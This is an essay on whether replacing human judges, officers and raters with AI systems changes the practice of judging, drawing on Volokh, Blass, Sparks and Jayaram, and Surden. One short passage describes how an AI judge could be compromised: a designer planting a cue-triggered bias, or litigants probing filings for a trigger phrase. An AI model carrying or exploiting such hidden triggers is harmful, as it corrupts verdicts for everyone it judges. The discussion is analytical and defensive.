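# When a machine replaces a human judge: what changes besides who judges

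## The argument that only the judge has changed

Courts, police forces, schools, licensing offices and many private firms judge people. Computers have done parts of this work for decades, and advances in artificial intelligence (AI) have brought them closer to doing the parts that require reading, weighing and giving reasons. Each time a machine replaces a person, somebody has to decide whether the change needs its own moral justification. A common answer is that it needs none, because people already had the right to judge these cases and the machine reaches the same results, so only the judge is different. This can be called the mere substitution argument. It appears in writing on law and on computing, often as an unstated assumption.

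Suppose a traffic officer with a radar gun stops speeding drivers. The town then replaces the officer with a camera that measures the same speeds, photographs the number plates and triggers the same fines. Michael Genesereth has suggested that a phone might warn its owner about speeding, much as a friendly officer would. In *Observing the Effects of Automating the Judicial System with Behavioral Equivalence*, Joseph Blass adds that the same phone could act as an unfriendly officer and write the ticket.

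A judge rules on legal questions, such as whether the jury may hear a witness repeat what someone else said. When a language model replaces the judge, it reads the filings and produces a ruling with reasons. Eric Posner and Shivam Saran have given a model a judge's task in experiments. The law professor Eugene Volokh, whose proposal Blass discusses, would let an AI judge real cases if its written opinions persuaded human experts.

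In the third replacement, the judge scores answers from language models rather than ruling on a defendant. Companies that build these models have paid human raters to read two answers to a question and score which is better. An AI grader, a model that scores the output of AI models, can do this instead. Developers use the scores to train models and to choose between them.

The argument uses "judge" broadly, to mean anyone or anything that assesses a person, an act or a piece of work and whose verdict has consequences. A radar gun is not a judge because it only measures speed, but an officer who acts on the reading is, and so is a camera system that sends out fines. The broad definition is useful because people defend the camera, the courtroom model and the grader in the same way. It also makes it easier to spot objections that hold in only one setting. For example, an objection based on resentment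 can apply to fining a driver but not to giving a low score to machine-written text.

In *Are There Decisions Computers Should Never Make?* (1979), James Moor distinguished merely arriving at a decision, which a coin toss can do, from examining and weighing the options first. His example of a machine that weighs options was Arthur Samuel's checkers program, which looked a few moves ahead, scored the resulting positions and improved its scoring as it played. Moor saw no reason to make consciousness a condition of deciding, since people often choose their clothes or steer through heavy traffic without noticing that they are deciding anything.

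### The steps

The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. A human may judge these cases in this way.
2. The machine gives the same verdicts on the same cases.
3. Who judges makes no moral difference in itself.
4. So the machine may judge them, and nothing ethical has changed.

A verdict is the outcome a judge gives in one case: a fine, a ruling that the jury may hear the testimony, a score of seven out of ten. Discretion is a judge's freedom to depart from a rule, or to choose among permitted outcomes, in a particular case. An officer uses discretion when waving on a driver who is rushing to hospital, and so does a trial judge who could lawfully rule either way on a piece of evidence. A practice is all the judging of one kind, including how many cases come up for judgment, what records survive and who can object. The practice of speed enforcement, for example, includes the verdict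 on each driver who is stopped, but also the drivers whom the officer never saw.

The argument depends on Step 1, which supplies a permission that people already accept. Even two opponents in an early dispute over AI agreed that a computer should not do a task that nobody should do. In 1976 the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum published *Computer Power and Human Reason*, a book against handing certain tasks to machines, and John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI research, reviewed it harshly. Weizenbaum (1976) granted the point in *A Response to John McCarthy*, but the two still disagreed about giving computers tasks that are fit for people.

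Step 2 requires the machine to give the same verdicts, and whether it does has to be tested. Moor proposed two kinds of evidence, the record of past decisions and the justifications given for them. The record is enough when standards are clear; a bettor who keeps picking winning horses doesn't need to explain the picks. When standards are fuzzy, as in Moor's example of a professor's grades, no one can count the correct decisions, so the justifications matter more. Moor also described MYCIN, a program that advised doctors on treating bacterial infections and could explain how it reached its advice. In a preliminary evaluation, experts found its recommendations acceptable in 75% of cases, though they disagreed among themselves on some cases.

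The speed camera is near the clear end of this range, and the courtroom model and the AI grader are well towards the fuzzy end. Two competent people often score the same essay differently, so for the model and the grader, "the same verdicts" can hardly mean more than verdicts a competent person might have given. That is a looser standard than step 2 first suggests. Even the camera may fail step 2 if it fines the driver on the way to hospital whom the officer would have let go.

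Weizenbaum rejected step 3, the claim that it makes no moral difference in itself who judges. He wrote in the book that a computer might sometimes reach correct judicial or psychiatric decisions, but "always and necessarily on bases no human being should be willing to accept". He saw the computer as an outsider to human affairs. Moor replied that this confuses a lack of information with a lack of competence. A visiting doctor may treat the members of a remote tribe better than anyone born into it, and a computer that never catches an infection may still be good at choosing drugs to treat one. Moor added that Weizenbaum had left it unclear whether "bases" meant the machine's inner workings or the reasons it could offer. If it meant the reasons, we can't rule out in advance that a machine might give excellent ones.

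Moor has the stronger argument about competence, but his reply does not answer a different objection in Weizenbaum's letter to McCarthy, which concerns psychotherapy. Both Weizenbaum and McCarthy thought that people should practise psychotherapy in some circumstances, and McCarthy, according to Weizenbaum, saw nothing wrong with a machine therapist that cured its patients. Weizenbaum answered that prefrontal lobotomy also "cures" certain disorders, while doing other harm, and that patients treated by a computer would come to see themselves as mere objects. Whether they would is a factual question, and he offered a fear rather than evidence. But his objection does not depend on the machine making mistakes. It also does not strictly contradict step 3, because the harm lies in what the arrangement does to the patient, not simply in the therapist being a machine. A person could accept all three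 premises and still share Weizenbaum's worry, which suggests that the premises leave something out.

Moor allowed one exception. He held that computers should never decide what our basic goals and values are, or how to rank them, because people use those standards to assess every other use of a computer. Deborah Johnson (2025), in *Moor's 'Are There Decisions Computers Should Never Make?'*, disputes that anyone can keep to this limit, because values are intertwined with computer decision making. Moor's later work gives her some support. In a 1985 essay he pointed out that even a programmer who wants an unbiased airline reservation system has to decide in what order to list the flights and how many to show at once, and each choice builds in a view of what matters. Similarly, the operator of a speed camera has to choose how far over the limit a driver may go before being fined, and an automated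 grader has to trade brevity against completeness. These choices are small compared with the goals Moor had in mind, such as promoting human life and happiness. His exception may therefore survive as a ban on letting machines set ultimate ends, but it seems too simple to say that machines otherwise only apply values and never settle any.

### Old questions or new ones

Philosophers of computing have argued since the 1970s over whether computers raise new moral questions or old ones in new settings. Walter Maner, who gave computer ethics its name, argued in *Is Computer Ethics Unique?* that some of the issues take on the unique properties of the technology, and that people have to find new values and principles where analogies from outside computing fail. Moor (1985), in *What Is Computer Ethics?*, attributed the problems to "policy vacuums", which arise when computers let people do things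 for which they have no rules. Often people also lack the concepts to frame a rule, as when lawyers had to work out whether a program was more like an idea, a text or a process. Johnson (1999), in *Sorting Out the Uniqueness of Computer-Ethical Issues*, called the problems new species of traditional moral issues. On her account, privacy, harm and property are familiar issues, but the technology adds features that make the familiar norms hard to apply, and no new ethical theory is necessary.

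The mere substitution argument does not follow from Johnson's view, against Maner, that there is no new ethics. She compares writing a paper with a pencil, a typewriter and a computer. The physical events differ each time, but the difference seems not to matter morally. Buying something from a computerised business is different. The customer still hands over money for a product, but the purchase now also creates a lasting record, which the business can combine with others into a profile. Johnson concludes that a change of instrument often changes the moral character of what people do, even though old moral ideas are enough to describe the change. Felix Pinkert makes a related point about degree in *Week 8*, his lecture notes on computer ethics for students at Warwick. People have always found things out about someone they have just met, but a computer lets them do it so much more thoroughly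 that the ethical evaluation can change.

### The assumption in legal scholarship

Blass reports that much writing on AI and law argues or assumes that an AI system that reaches the same legal decisions as people do now might reasonably replace them. On this view, the only outputs of a court that matter are its decisions and their justifications, so if neither changes, the legal system as a whole has not changed significantly.

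What researchers have chosen to model is part of the background to this argument. HYPO, a family of programs developed by Kevin Ashley and colleagues, stores decided cases as sets of legally relevant factors. Given a new case, a HYPO program finds the stored case that shares the most factors with it and proposes the same outcome. It then finds the closest case that went the other way, argues from the differences, and answers that argument. This reproduces a good deal of legal reasoning, but the program supplies both sides of the argument and the litigants have no part in it. Blass is careful to say that the designers of such systems do not claim the systems should replace judges. Legal scholars have gone on to ask which parts of the process a computer could take over, and they too have looked mostly at what happens inside the courtroom.

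The description fits some of these writers better than others. Paul Gowder would let a machine decide whether something counts as a vehicle under a rule that bans vehicles from a park, but he thinks procedural justice still requires human judges. Cary Coglianese and David Lehr, who favour machine learning in government agencies, list emotional and dignitary harm among its risks. The assumption reflects what people tend to focus on more than a position they hold, and few people would defend it if it were stated outright.

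Blass's version requires the reasons to match as well as the verdicts, while step 2 requires only that the verdicts match. But even if the ticketing phone followed exactly the reasoning of the officer it replaces, drivers would lose the chance to talk their way out of a ticket, or to have a court dismiss it because the officer failed to turn up. Blass calls this an enormous change in the process. He does not call it bad on balance, since society might gain if more enforcement is a good thing, and drivers would know exactly why they had to pay.

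### Judging as well, and keeping the practice the same

The phone example shows that the mere substitution argument conflates two questions, whether the machine judges as well as the person did and whether the practice stays the same once the machine is in place. Steps 1 to 3 concern the machine's competence and its standing to judge. The claim in step 4 that nothing ethical has changed is partly about the practice, but none of the premises covers how many cases the machine will judge, what it will store or who will be able to answer back.

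Moor noticed a shift of this kind in 1985. He wrote that people first ask how well a computer does an activity, and once computers have become part of the activity, they start to ask "What is the nature and value of such and such an activity?" His example was the 1984 American presidential election. Computers had counted votes for years, and people naturally asked how efficiently they did so. In 1984 the television networks also used computers to project the result, and announced the winner while people were still voting in more than half the states. Moor thought this was likely to affect how many people voted and for whom. The question of what makes an election fair would have come up even if every ballot had been counted perfectly.

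Engineers who study how people work with machines also reject the idea of a clean swap. Dekker and Woods (2002), in *MABA-MABA or Abracadabra?*, criticised the old method of dividing up work by listing what "men are better at" and what "machines are better at". They argued that such lists treat the two as interchangeable, when automation in fact transforms what people do and forces them to adapt their skills and routines. Others in the field call that idea the "substitution myth". *Detecting Occurrences of the “Substitution Myth”* points out that when work moves from a person to a machine, someone has to supervise the machine, which nobody had to do before. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence and Robotics* observes that technologies make some uses easier and therefore more common. A town that finds fines easy to issue may well issue more of them.

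Blass assumes that technology will one day reproduce any legal ruling together with its explanation, and that someone has properly authorised its use. He then asks what would still be different about the practice of judging. To answer this, he uses behavioural equivalence, the idea from computer science that two systems count as the same for an observer who cannot tell their behaviour apart.

Competence and practice also call for different evidence. To find out whether a camera, a courtroom model or an automated grader judges as well as a person, a tester can give both the same cases and compare their results, and their reasons too where the standards are fuzzy. But testing them on the same cases, however many, won't show how many more drivers will be fined next year or how long the town will keep the photographs. To learn that, someone has to examine the institution before and after the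 machine arrives. Most of what follows is about practice.

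## The case for accepting a machine whose verdicts are as good

Eugene Volokh's *Chief Justice Robots* (2019) is the fullest defence of a machine judge. He asks readers to imagine a program that can write legal argument as well as a lawyer, and argues that the same technology could then serve as a judge. No program could do this when he wrote, and he allowed that none ever might, but he wanted to know what courts should do if one could.

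Volokh starts from the principle that people should assess what a judge produces, not the method. If a computer diagnoses illnesses reliably enough, doctors should use it, whether or not anyone wants to call it intelligent. He imagines two designs for a machine judge. Judge Hal holds the rules of law and instructions for applying them. Judge Robby generates millions of possible opinions and screens them against precedent, which hardly looks like following rules. If expert readers found Robby's opinions more faithful to the law than Hal's, Volokh would prefer Robby. He treats mercy and wisdom the same way, since a machine incapable of compassion could still hand down judgments that people recognise as compassionate.

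He does want an AI judge to give written reasons, because it has no personal reputation for people to trust and a bare result would not be credible. But he doesn't think the reasons need to describe how the program reached its result. He points out that human judges often can't say with confidence why they believed one witness over another, and that they too offer whatever explanation they hope will persuade.

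### The opinion-writing contest

Volokh names his test after John Henry, the railway worker of American legend who raced a steam drill. In the "Modified John Henry Test", the program and, say, ten people carry out the same ten tasks, and a panel of experts assesses the work without knowing which contestant is the machine. The program passes if it does at least as well as the average human contestant. It needn't match the best one, because a railway could never have hired a whole team of workers as good as John Henry. The human contestants must come from the right pool, so a program considered for the Supreme Court would compete with experienced appellate judges rather than typical trial judges.

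When the task is judging, the panel might consist of retired judges, and the criterion is persuasion. Volokh chose it because lawyers disagree about what makes a ruling fair or correct. After reading an opinion, panel members would have to agree with the result, not grade the craftsmanship. The judge could be built around the same criterion. For each possible result *r*, the program writes the most persuasive opinion it can, *M(r)*, and estimates how persuasive that opinion is, *P(M(r))*. It then adopts the result with the highest score.

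Questions of fact, such as whether a witness lied, have right answers, so they need a different contest. The contestants would watch recorded testimony from cases where the organisers know the truth, perhaps because decisive evidence turned up later, and the panel would score them on accuracy.

Volokh would introduce AI judges in stages. Courts would begin with AI interpreters, and lawyers with programs that write briefs. Judges would then try AI staff attorneys, which would draft opinions for them to edit. If judges hardly ever needed to change the drafts, the court could let the program decide, much as a law firm makes an associate a partner and stops checking every brief. Businesses could agree to AI arbitration long before anyone imposed an AI judge on an unwilling defendant. Making AI programs judges in the American federal courts would require a constitutional amendment, and Volokh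 is willing to leave the most divisive constitutional questions to a council of humans. He also accepts that it might be right not to have AI judges at all if the public refused to regard them as legitimate.

Persuasion is the weakest part of the scheme. Volokh expects retired judges to be good at spotting manipulation, and he asks how anyone could keep agreeing with a judge's rulings and still call it a bad judge. That is a fair reply when the contestants write about as well as ordinary lawyers. But if a program could convince the panel of either result, its win would show skill in advocacy and be poor evidence that it had picked the right side. Volokh concedes a similar problem when a ruling depends on how a new legal rule will work in practice. The panel's foresight is limited, so a win may only reflect the panel's mistakes. He still thinks the contest is the best measure available, and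 he may be right, given how loosely governments choose human judges.

### The condition about hacking

Volokh would accept an AI judge only if its operators could protect it adequately against hacking and similar attacks. An outsider or a dishonest designer might alter the code so that it favours one side whenever a certain cue appears in a case. A litigant might also find and exploit a glitch, for example by putting in every filing a phrase that happened to accompany winning arguments in the training data.

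Human judges have comparable weaknesses, since people can bribe or threaten them, or hire lawyers the judges like. Volokh still thinks a machine's weaknesses may be more dangerous. One program might decide most of the cases in a jurisdiction, so someone who corrupted it would gain far more than by bribing a single judge. People also know roughly what mistakes human judges make, and nobody expects a human judge to rule for one side just because it used certain words.

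Volokh's remedies partly conflict. If the government published the program, an advocacy group could check it for racial bias by submitting the same case twice with only the defendant's race changed, which nobody can reliably do with a human judge. But a wealthy litigant could use the same access to try thousands of versions of a filing until one triggered a glitch. Volokh concludes that the danger is serious but does not rule out AI judging.

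The contest cannot establish that a program meets this condition. A program could win every contest and still be unsafe to appoint, because test cases, whether ten or a thousand, show how it handles ordinary filings, while an attacker would search for an unusual filing that makes it fail.

### Freedom from an official's will

Volokh asks only whether a machine judge would be good enough. In *Rule by Automation*, Sparks and Jayaram (2022) argue that replacing officials with machines can make people freer and more equal, even where the officials mean well. They define "rule by automation" as any system that replaces human discretion in administering, enforcing or adjudicating the law, such as a red-light camera or a program that decides who gets bail.

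They draw on neo-republicanism, a theory of freedom developed mostly by the philosopher Philip Pettit. Its standard example is a slave whose kind master never interferes but who is still unfree, because the master could interfere whenever he liked. Neo-republicans call this domination. Someone dominates you if they have arbitrary power to interfere intentionally with your choices. "Arbitrary" here means uncontrolled, rather than random or unreasonable. A storm can't dominate you, even if it wrecks your plans, because it has no intentions. In *Domination and Subordination*, Pettit (2026) prefers to speak of "independency" from another's will, because "independence" suggests self-sufficiency. His practical check is the "eyeball test", which people pass if they can look one another in the eye without fear or deference.

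Laws reduce domination by controlling what officials may do. But officials have to interpret and apply the laws, so their own will still affects decisions. Pettit finds this acceptable if people can contest decisions and punish abuse, if officials are trustworthy by local standards, and if citizens have equal influence over the laws, which must rest on reasons that everyone can accept.

Sparks and Jayaram doubt that this is enough. They use the example of the rule that lets police search someone on "reasonable suspicion". Even if all citizens had an equal say in adopting the rule and could challenge any search, the authorities would often defer to the officer because the standard is so vague. The person stopped would still depend on what the officer chose to do. Pettit might answer that no state can enforce its laws without some such discretion. Sparks and Jayaram reply that automation offers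 an alternative.

They give three reasons why automation reduces domination:

1. An automated system is not an agent. It has no will or intentions, so on Pettit's definition it cannot dominate anyone.
2. It follows its rules without leaving room for discretion, so decisions no longer vary from one official to the next. If the rules are transparent enough, people can also plan around them.
3. Nobody's fate depends on its mood, or on whether they showed it enough respect.

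The reasons fit a speed camera very well but a courtroom model less well, because a model has to interpret a standard like "reasonable suspicion" to apply it, and litigants may learn which tone or phrasing improves their chances, as Volokh feared. Tuning a filing to suit a model is not so different in practice from flattering a judge, although only the judge has a will. Sparks and Jayaram also exclude any advanced AI with something equivalent to a will, which they considered remote from their concerns. The first reason would not hold for such a system.

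### Whose will does the machine carry out?

One objection is that an automated system carries out the will of whoever designed or installed it. Officials who used to favour certain applicants one at a time could build the same preference into software.

Sparks and Jayaram reply that general laws face the same objection. Legislators can write their own will into a statute, but they do it in advance and for everyone, without deciding any particular person's case. Sparks and Jayaram quote Frank Lovett, another neo-republican, who argues that members of a subordinate group benefit when public rules replace case-by-case power, because they know where they stand, can make plans, and need not curry favour with the powerful. Software that fixes its criteria in advance brings the same benefits, even if the criteria came from officials with an agenda.

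They acknowledge that this is only a partial answer, since a government can also dominate people through general laws. So they adopt conditions from Pettit's account of legitimate lawmaking. The people's representatives, or their delegates, must put the system in place. Citizens must be able to contest its decisions. And designers must restrict it to factors that everyone can accept as relevant. They imagine a bank whose loan algorithm meets none of these conditions. The public has no say in choosing the bank's officers, customers can't contest a refusal, and the criteria serve the bank. Automating this bank's loan decisions does not make its customers freer.

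These conditions help explain why Hamilton (2025) can start from the same idea of liberty and arrive at a warning. In *Digital Domination*, he argues that the algorithms behind digital advertising and social media already threaten republican freedom, which he describes as freedom from unaccountable power. The two positions are compatible because a social media company's algorithm is much more like the bank's than like a public system that citizens control and can challenge.

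Contestability poses some difficulty for Sparks and Jayaram, because an appeal to a human official brings discretion back. They answer that automating only the first decision is still worthwhile, since a wrong decision has consequences even if someone later reverses it. They also suggest automating the appeals, which seems less promising. A second program that applies the same rules might catch a misread document, but it would not help someone who objects that the rule fits their case badly.

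Some neo-republicans raise the deeper problem that domination may not require anyone's will. Dorothea Gädeke imagines a mugger in a park in a sexist society. He could overpower men and women alike, but the state would effectively punish him for attacking a man, so his power does not put men in a lower position. On this view, domination is unequal standing, and removing the human official need not remove it.

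Sparks and Jayaram respond by turning from freedom to equality. On Paul Gowder's account, the rule of law makes people more equal only if officials interpret the rules in good faith and draw no irrelevant distinctions between citizens. Sparks and Jayaram argue that an automated system may be badly designed but never acts in bad faith, because it has no ends of its own, and that nobody need regard it as a social superior. This answers the worry about officials who treat citizens as inferiors. It is less help to people whom the rules themselves place in a lower position, since a program can apply an unequal rule with perfect consistency. Whether the system treats them as equals depends on whether its designers used only factors that everyone can accept.

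Sparks and Jayaram concede one limit. They suspect that anyone who imagines a machine sentencing them to prison will feel uneasy, even if the sentence is perfectly just. Their best explanation is that people can also judge a human official who judges them. They can blame or resent the official, who is likely to feel it, and this gives them some influence over how they are treated. People can criticise an automated system, but it makes little sense to resent one, and its designers are far away and can often say that they never foresaw the case. Automation may therefore deprive people of a valuable relationship with those who hold power over them. Sparks and Jayaram are unsure whether a democratic community needs that relationship or could manage with criticism alone. Two law professors who discussed Volokh's proposal in the news site Axios' *Can judging be automated?* were less hesitant. Ian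 Kerr holds that the process is the point of judging, and Ryan Calo holds that dignity requires a human hearing.

### Reading private messages without a human reader

A computer can also judge people before any official has heard of them. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, the US National Security Agency (NSA) used computers to sift communications for signs of terrorism and pick out the few that an intelligence officer should read. Richard Posner's *Our Domestic Intelligence Crisis* (2005) defended the practice. Posner, then a federal appeals judge (and not the Eric Posner who ran the experiments with a courtroom model), argued that machine collection and processing of data "cannot, as such, invade privacy", because a computer is not a sentient being. He thought the sifting, if anything, protects privacy, since it keeps people from reading most messages.

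In *Privacy, Surveillance, and Law*, Posner distinguishes a pure interest in concealment from the fear that someone will use the information against you. A woman might be distressed to learn that a stranger in a remote country had seen nude photographs of her, taken in secret, before they were destroyed. Her distress would be real even though she had suffered no practical harm. If the stranger had used the photographs to blackmail her, she would have a different and stronger grievance. Posner's point about sentience addresses the first kind of injury, because a search program can't gawp at anyone, but it doesn't address the second.

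When Google introduced Gmail, its computers scanned users' email to choose advertisements, and one executive compared worrying about this to worrying about your dog seeing you naked. In *Surveillance by Algorithm* (2014), the security expert Bruce Schneier answered that a dog can't remember the details or tell anyone. A computer makes decisions based on the data it receives, he argued, and the people it watches can't confirm that it keeps no copy or that no human will see the result. Criminals can steal stored data, and government agencies can demand it. Leaked documents had just revealed that the British agency GCHQ had collected millions of webcam images from Yahoo users, a surprising number of them sexually explicit.

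Princeton CITP's *Twenty-First Century Wiretapping* distinguishes two objections. One is to storing data, which creates risks of misuse even if nobody plans to use it. The other is to what algorithms trigger, such as sending a record to a human analyst. An algorithm can also act without an analyst. If a program scanned a man's messages and automatically barred him from flying, it would have used his messages against him even though no human had read them.

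In *How to Make Warrantless Electronic Surveillance Accountable Without Endangering National Security*, Posner (2006) told a congressional committee that people dislike eavesdropping mainly because they fear what strangers might do with the information. He therefore proposed long prison sentences for anyone who used the intercepts for a purpose other than national security. If the NSA found out that an innocent American was evading income tax, it could not tell the tax authorities. This safeguard restricts how the information is used, and there is no obvious reason to drop it when a program rather than a person acts on what it finds.

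### What these arguments support

Volokh defends steps 2 and 3 of the mere substitution argument. His contest is a demanding test of step 2, since the program has to match human judges in its reasons as well as its results. Because the panel doesn't know who wrote what, it has to assess the work as step 3 recommends. In a footnote, Volokh adds that if a machine's decisions were as persuasive as a human's, he would see no reason to prefer one inscrutable judge to the other. He does expect other things to change, and part of his case is that AI judges would be faster and cheaper, and would open the courts to people who can't afford them now.

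Posner's claim is often used to reassure people in the same way, but his argument is different. It doesn't rely on step 1, the permission that humans already have, because he was defending computer searches of communications that officers would often have needed a warrant to intercept. It also conflicts with step 3. If a program's reading is harmless because the program is not sentient, then it matters morally whether a person or a machine does the reading.

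Sparks and Jayaram reject step 3 more openly. They see a large moral difference between a human official, who has a will, and an automated system, which doesn't. They also doubt step 1, at least where officials have wide discretion. They accept the first half of the conclusion, that the machine may judge, if the public controls it and their other conditions hold, but they don't accept that nothing ethical has changed. They favour automation because it changes citizens' relationship with the people who govern them, and they admit that one change, having nobody to blame, may be a loss.

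## Why equal verdicts do not guarantee an equal practice

The mere substitution argument can fail even if step 3 is true and it makes no moral difference in itself who judges. Suppose nobody has reason to prefer a human judge to a machine, and the machine has matched the human on every case in a long trial. Letting the machine take over may still be wrong, because people allowed the human to judge under certain conditions, and those conditions may not hold for the machine.

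In the town that replaces its traffic officer with a camera, the residents had accepted an officer who stopped one car at a time and went home at night. Nobody wrote these conditions down, because no officer could have worked any other way. Step 1 of the argument is that a human may judge these cases "in this way", which could mean two things. If it means only the verdicts, a fine for anyone over the limit, the camera does the same, but it is doubtful that the residents ever agreed to fines without the conditions. If it means the whole practice the residents were used to, they did agree to it, but the camera does something else. The argument seems to work only because it is easy to read the phrase broadly in step 1 and narrowly in step 2.

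A defender could reply that the residents approved of fining speeders without qualification and would have welcomed more fines. That may be true of this town, but nobody can learn what the residents approved of by comparing the camera's verdicts with the officer's.

### Equivalent to whom?

Behavioural equivalence, an idea Blass borrows from computer science, always depends on an observer. A program uses time and memory as well as giving an answer, so it is hard to say what counts as its behaviour. Programming language researchers therefore ask only whether a particular observer can tell two systems apart.

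Blass illustrates this with washing up. For a child who takes a clean glass from the cupboard the next day, washing by hand and using the dishwasher are equivalent, because the child sees only the clean glass. The parent who does the washing can easily tell the two methods apart. Neither the child nor the parent is mistaken, and there is no further fact about whether the methods are "really" the same.

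His other example is a pair of programs that add 47 and 85. One adds the digits from right to left and carries the one, which takes three operations. The other repeatedly adds one to the first number and subtracts one from the second until the second reaches zero, which takes eighty-five operations. A user who sees only the answer, 132, can't distinguish the programs, but a programmer trying to find out why her computer has slowed down can.

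To apply this to a court, an analyst chooses the part a machine will replace and an observer, lists what the observer can see, and checks whether the observer could tell the old part from the new one. Since judges differ, the analyst might collect rulings from five judges and a program and see whether anyone can pick out the program's.

Whether a program counts as equivalent to a judge depends heavily on the observer. Blass first considers the judicial system, which reviews its own work through appeals. For this observer, a difference counts only if it would have given someone grounds to overturn a case. Appeals courts let a verdict stand if an error was "harmless", meaning roughly that it didn't affect the result, so a program that made a dozen harmless errors in every trial would count as equivalent to one that made none. Appeals also mostly concern one case at a time. Suppose the law lets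 judges admit or exclude a certain kind of disputed evidence, and they admit it about half the time. A program that always admitted it might never give anyone grounds for appeal, but defendants as a group would face a very different court.

The observer at the other extreme sees everything, including which steps an addition program went through and whether a judge read her clerk's draft opinion before signing it. For such an observer, a process is equivalent only to itself. No single person sees that much, but Blass argues that society as a whole comes close. Litigants, lawyers, reporters, campaigners and legislators each watch some part of the courts, and some people care even about the coffee in the jurors' waiting room. He concludes that no replacement can be equivalent for everyone.

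This conclusion is less damaging to automation than it sounds, because it follows almost from the definition and applies to any change, however trivial. Blass doesn't treat it as a reason to leave courts as they are. But anyone who claims that a replacement changes nothing has to say which observers would notice no change, and why the others don't matter.

### Four kinds of trade-off

Blass sorts the changes that a replacement can bring into four kinds of trade-off, each of which can be a gain or a loss.

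Informational access is what people can learn from the system. After police in Kentucky killed Breonna Taylor in 2020, a grand juror publicly contradicted the state attorney general's account of how the jury decided on charges. If a program had made that decision, there might have been no juror to speak out.

How a court receives arguments affects how people can take part. A lawyer who argues a motion aloud can see that the judge has misunderstood and correct the mistake, which isn't possible in a written brief. A program that reads filings might process typed pages well but handwriting badly, which would hurt people who represent themselves and write their filings by hand.

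Reasoning trade-offs concern how the system reaches its conclusions. Blass borrows a puzzle in which grainy footage shows twenty-five prisoners in a yard, twenty-four beating a guard to death and one trying to stop them. A program that picked any one of them would have a 96% chance of picking a guilty man, above the 90% that judges in one study generally treated as proof beyond reasonable doubt. But its only evidence against him would be that he was in the yard.

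Outcome trade-offs are changes in the verdicts themselves. Reformers may want these changes, for example to reduce racial disparities in sentencing, but Blass thinks they are the worst kind of trade-off to cause by accident.

Step 2 covers only outcomes, and Volokh's contest, which compares written opinions, adds only the reasoning on the page. Both would miss changes in information and process. Reforms can also change parts of a practice that they were not meant to alter. The Sentencing Reform Act of 1984 was supposed to make American judges' sentences more uniform. According to Blass, it unexpectedly led most defendants to take plea deals instead of going to trial and risking a sentence under the new guidelines. A study of judges' sentences alone would have missed this.

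### When a cost does the work of a right

Some conditions of a practice are hard to see because they consist of things people don't do. *Structural Rights in Privacy* (Surden 2007) explains how such conditions can protect people as a legal right would.

Surden begins with the legal theorist Wesley Hohfeld, who defined a right by the duties of other people. On this account, my right to be left alone on my land is your duty to stay off it. Surden points out that prices, social disapproval and physical barriers can also make people refrain from something, and that all of them, like law, work by making the conduct more burdensome. A tall fence keeps strangers off my land much as trespass law does. So when a society relies on a barrier instead of a law, he suggests treating the barrier as the source of something like a right.

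A latent structural constraint is an obstacle that results from the state of technology, unlike a fence, which somebody builds to restrict people. Surden's simplest example is a closed bag. People expect its contents to be private because onlookers can't see inside from a distance. As long as that remains true, lawmakers don't need to forbid anyone to look.

Paper court records provided a similar protection. They are public, and some contain social security numbers and financial details. But anyone who wanted those details had to visit the records office, ask a clerk for large files and search thousands of pages by hand. A determined person could do this once, but hardly anyone could do it routinely. Courts removed that protection when they put searchable records on public websites, even though the records were already public.

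People tend to overlook these constraints because they are not written down and, while they hold, there is no misconduct to complain about. Surden adds that when there is no law, we can infer little about what lawmakers wanted. They may have decided that an interest deserved no protection, or they may never have had to think about it. This weakens the reply that the town's residents attached no conditions to their traffic officer, since they had no occasion to do so.

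The protection can also disappear abruptly. A law deters by degrees, because people weigh the gain from breaking it against the penalty and the chance of being caught and convicted. A physical or technical barrier is closer to all or nothing. If a car's computer limits it to 100 miles an hour, the driver can't go 110 whatever the fine, but once somebody disables the limiter, nothing prevents it. Surden compares the loss of a latent constraint to the repeal of a privacy law, except that no legislature has voted on it.

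Surden's main illustration is radio-frequency identification (RFID), which was spreading when he wrote. A shop that wants only a faster checkout attaches a tiny chip with an antenna to each product, so that a reader several feet away can identify the product by radio. The checkout could, in theory, process a full shopping cart without anyone unloading it. But radio waves also pass through the side of a bag. Surden imagines that most goods carry these tags, and that a school principal confiscates an illicit magazine from a student and puts it in a briefcase to throw away later. Someone with a reader could detect the magazine and draw the wrong conclusion about the principal. Tags can also give every item its own number. Every can of a given soda has the same barcode, but a tag could link one discarded can to the person who bought it.

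### Three questions about a replacement

Surden closes with three questions about a new technology. What cost does it reduce? What unwanted conduct did that cost prevent? What else could prevent the conduct while leaving the technology's good uses alone? With some changes, these questions yield a test for replacing a human judge with a machine:

1. What limits did the human work under that the machine does not?
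2. Which of those limits protected something worth keeping?
3. Does a rule, or some other safeguard, now do that work?

The first question covers more than costs. A human judge sits in a public room, hears one case at a time and gets tired. Blass's observers help identify such limits, because a clerk, a litigant and a court reporter will each notice some that the others miss.

Suppose a court wants a program to rule on evidence in place of a trial judge. One limit on the judge was that she had to hear both lawyers before ruling, which gave them a chance to correct her. That seems worth keeping, and the court could keep it by having the program issue a provisional ruling and consider replies before the ruling becomes final. Another limit was the judge's crowded calendar, which made everyone wait. Few people would miss the delays, although lawyers may have chosen their objections more carefully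 when each one took up time. If every limit were like the calendar, the mere substitution argument would survive this test.

The third question needs care, because a rule often protects people less well than the barrier it replaces. A law against scanning strangers' bags would deter some people, but before RFID almost nobody could do it. So Surden also considers rebuilding the barrier, for example by requiring encryption in every tag. Publishers similarly added technical locks to their works when photocopiers, computers and the internet made copying easy. The town could likewise either forbid its staff to look up drivers who weren't speeding or buy a camera that photographs only cars over the limit.

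Surden notices a political advantage in thinking this way. People who ask for a new rule can say they want to keep a protection they already had, which is usually easier to defend than a demand for a new right. Under the mere substitution argument, critics must show that the machine does something new and wrong. The test shifts part of that burden to whoever removes the limit.

### Limits that also protected wrongdoers

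Many of these limits were accidental, and they helped the guilty as well as the innocent. A closed bag can hide a stolen watch or a diary. Paper files protected a witness's bank details but also made it harder to find out that a builder had cheated earlier customers. An officer who could be in only one place missed plenty of dangerous drivers. It is fair to ask why anyone should preserve such a limit just because it used to exist.

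Surden concedes much of this. He says that latent constraints prevent harmless and useful conduct along with the harmful kind, and still let some harm through. Laws have the same fault, since a speed limit of 65 miles an hour forbids some safe driving at 67. He therefore advises against copying the old constraint into a new rule. His principle of "least constraint" is to keep preventing only the conduct known to be undesirable and to allow everything else. For example, a court could black out social security numbers in its records and let everyone search the rest.

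The objection shows that a machine need not work under every limit that a human did, but it doesn't save the mere substitution argument. Someone who welcomes the removal of a limit is saying that the practice has changed for the better, which contradicts the claim that nothing ethical has changed. They have to defend the change as a reform.

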